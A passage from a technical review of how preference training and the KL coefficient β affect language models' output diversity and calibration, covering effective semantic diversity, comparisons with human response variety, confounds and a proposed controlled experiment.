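The best-known early comparison, in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), measured calibration rather than diversity. On part of MMLU, the model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

A small β could cause this by exaggerating the model's preference for one answer. But OpenAI published neither β nor the calibration of a supervised checkpoint, so GPT-4 is an example of the problem but poor evidence about its cause. Slocum and colleagues later provided more informative evidence when they compared DPO with its supervised starting point and then improved calibration by raising the entropy weight alone.

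### Counting only the outputs worth having

A model can score higher on all these measures of variety by producing outputs that differ but make no sense. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences between outputs that are good enough to use.

They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify a function's input but leave its purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs differ if they return different results for at least one input. The basic score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples. If 20 of the 32 programs are valid and they behave in 12 different ways, the score is 12/32, or 0.375.

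For stories, an AI judge rates the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of its two quality ratings, multiplied by 1 minus its similarity. A pair therefore scores zero if the stories are identical, however good they are, or if either story has a quality rating of zero.

Shypula and colleagues applied this to base, supervised and preference-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tulu models. The table compares the preference-trained models with the supervised ones, in standard deviations.

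| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

The gain on programs came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning. For DPO alone it was not statistically significant.

The preference-trained models' valid programs were more repetitive, but these models still produced more diverse samples overall because many more of their programs ran. Suppose a supervised model writes valid programs 40% of the time, and two valid programs differ 90% of the time. Two samples are then both valid and different 14% of the time. If preference training raises validity to 80% and lowers the share of valid pairs that differ to 70%, the chance rises to 45%.

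The same thing can happen when β changes. The three-response example from the first section shows this if A and B count as good and C as bad. Two samples from the reference model consist of one A and one B 30% of the time. At the optimum, this rises to 33% at β = 1 and 40% at β = 0.2, then falls to 28% at β = 0.1 and almost zero at β = 0.01. Entropy falls at every step. A developer who cares about useful variety might therefore choose a smaller β than one who looks only at entropy, though a very small β is bad by either standard.

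The quality threshold for programs is low, since a pointless program passes if it runs. A pairwise version of the score also counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken ones the other half would score about 0.5, although it produced only one distinct working program. Even so, the main finding is a serious objection to treating every fall in variety after preference training as a loss to users.

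Karouzos and colleagues found that some narrowing remains after filtering. On tasks with checkable answers, the Olmo base model's correct outputs were equivalent to 1.7 completely different ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 on most of these tasks after post-training. This reduced the value of repeated attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered accuracy because that answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

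### Models more varied than people

A base model can be more varied than the people it imitates, so Skobelev and colleagues compare models with human responses instead of with the base model, whose variety comparisons of training stages usually treat as the ideal. They divide the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people, or over-dispersed.

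Before any further training, four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models had median ratios of 0.74 to 1.64 on programming problems, measured by code structure. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied. On three opinion surveys, three of the models were less varied than human respondents, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. Qwen3.5-4B was therefore too repetitive on surveys and too varied on code. A single number for its sharpness would not show this difference, whatever KL coefficient its developers used.

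Supervised fine-tuning on human survey answers brought every model within 10% of the human level after roughly 3,000 examples. With less data, it could move a model further from that level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. This training used no preference data.

Random error explains part of this. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and fine-tuning on small samples produces a 60 to 40 split half the time and a 40 to 60 split the other half. The average is correct, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic error can make a model either more or less varied. In a simulation, small networks that started with nearly random predictions were too varied after training on little data, because they had not yet learned which tokens were common.

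For preference training, Skobelev and colleagues split the gap between model and human into two parts:

model − human = (model − optimum) + (optimum − human),

where each term is a collision probability and the model's is an average over repeated training runs. The first part comes from limited data, a limited network or unfinished training. The second is built into the objective, through the reward, the reference model and β, and more data would not remove it.

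Suppose people answer in the same proportions as the reference model in the three-response example, which has a collision probability of 0.38. The optimum at β = 0.1 has 0.66. If a trained policy has 0.50, its gap of 0.12 from people consists of −0.16 from training and +0.28 from the objective, so more than half of the sharpening implied by the objective has not yet appeared. The training part can also be positive, and it was probably large and positive in Kirk and colleagues' run at β = 1. The split is only arithmetic, and Skobelev and colleagues did not measure its parts in a preference-trained model, but it shows that a measured loss of variety is, on its own, weak evidence about β.

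### What else changes along with β

Supervised data is the most important confound in these comparisons because it determines the reference model. The Olmo results show how much the choice of teachers can matter.

The prompt format often changes at the same time, because chat models normally receive prompts in a template that marks the user's turn and the model's, while base models continue plain text. Karouzos and colleagues cite work showing that chat templates reduce variety on their own. When they suppressed the Think models' reasoning before the answer, variety recovered on almost none of the tasks. This largely rules out the reasoning format as the cause but does not test the template's effect.

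Preference data and reward models affect both the size of the reward gaps that β divides and which errors the policy learns. The learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy moves, so two released models with the same β can end training with very different degrees of sharpness.

Sampling settings can exaggerate the differences between stages, because a low temperature removes a larger share of the variety in samples from a model that is already sharper. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. At 0.6, a 60 to 40 split between two tokens becomes 66 to 34, and the chance that two samples differ falls only from 48% to 45%. A 90 to 10 split becomes about 97 to 3, and the chance falls from 18% to 5%.

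### A comparison that would isolate β

A clean test of how the KL coefficient β affects diversity would start every run from the same supervised checkpoint, which would also serve as the reference model. The preference data, reward model, reward scale, prompt template and sampling settings would stay fixed. Researchers would train at several closely spaced values of β, with several random seeds for each. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each β, because a rate that works with a weak KL penalty may overshoot with a strong one. RLHF would suit this test better than ordinary DPO, because a reward model with finite scores gives each β a definite optimum.

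For each run, researchers should report reward, KL and the variety among outputs for the same prompt at regular intervals, so that readers can compare policies at the same reward as well as after the same number of steps. They should report variety for all outputs and, separately, for those above a quality threshold.

For short responses, researchers could also estimate how sharp the optimum is without training a policy, by drawing many responses from the reference model, weighting each one by exp(r/β), and calculating the collision probability of the weighted sample. This takes very roughly e^KL samples, or about 22,000 for an optimum 10 nats from the reference model, so it would work only at moderate values of β. The difference between this estimate and the trained policy's collision probability is the part of the policy's sharpness due to training.

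A control with random rewards would test directly whether the training process itself reduces variety. If scores are random and unrelated to content, all responses have the same expected reward, so the optimum is the reference model at every positive value of the KL coefficient β. Any variety lost in these runs must therefore come from the training process, and a larger β may or may not prevent that loss.
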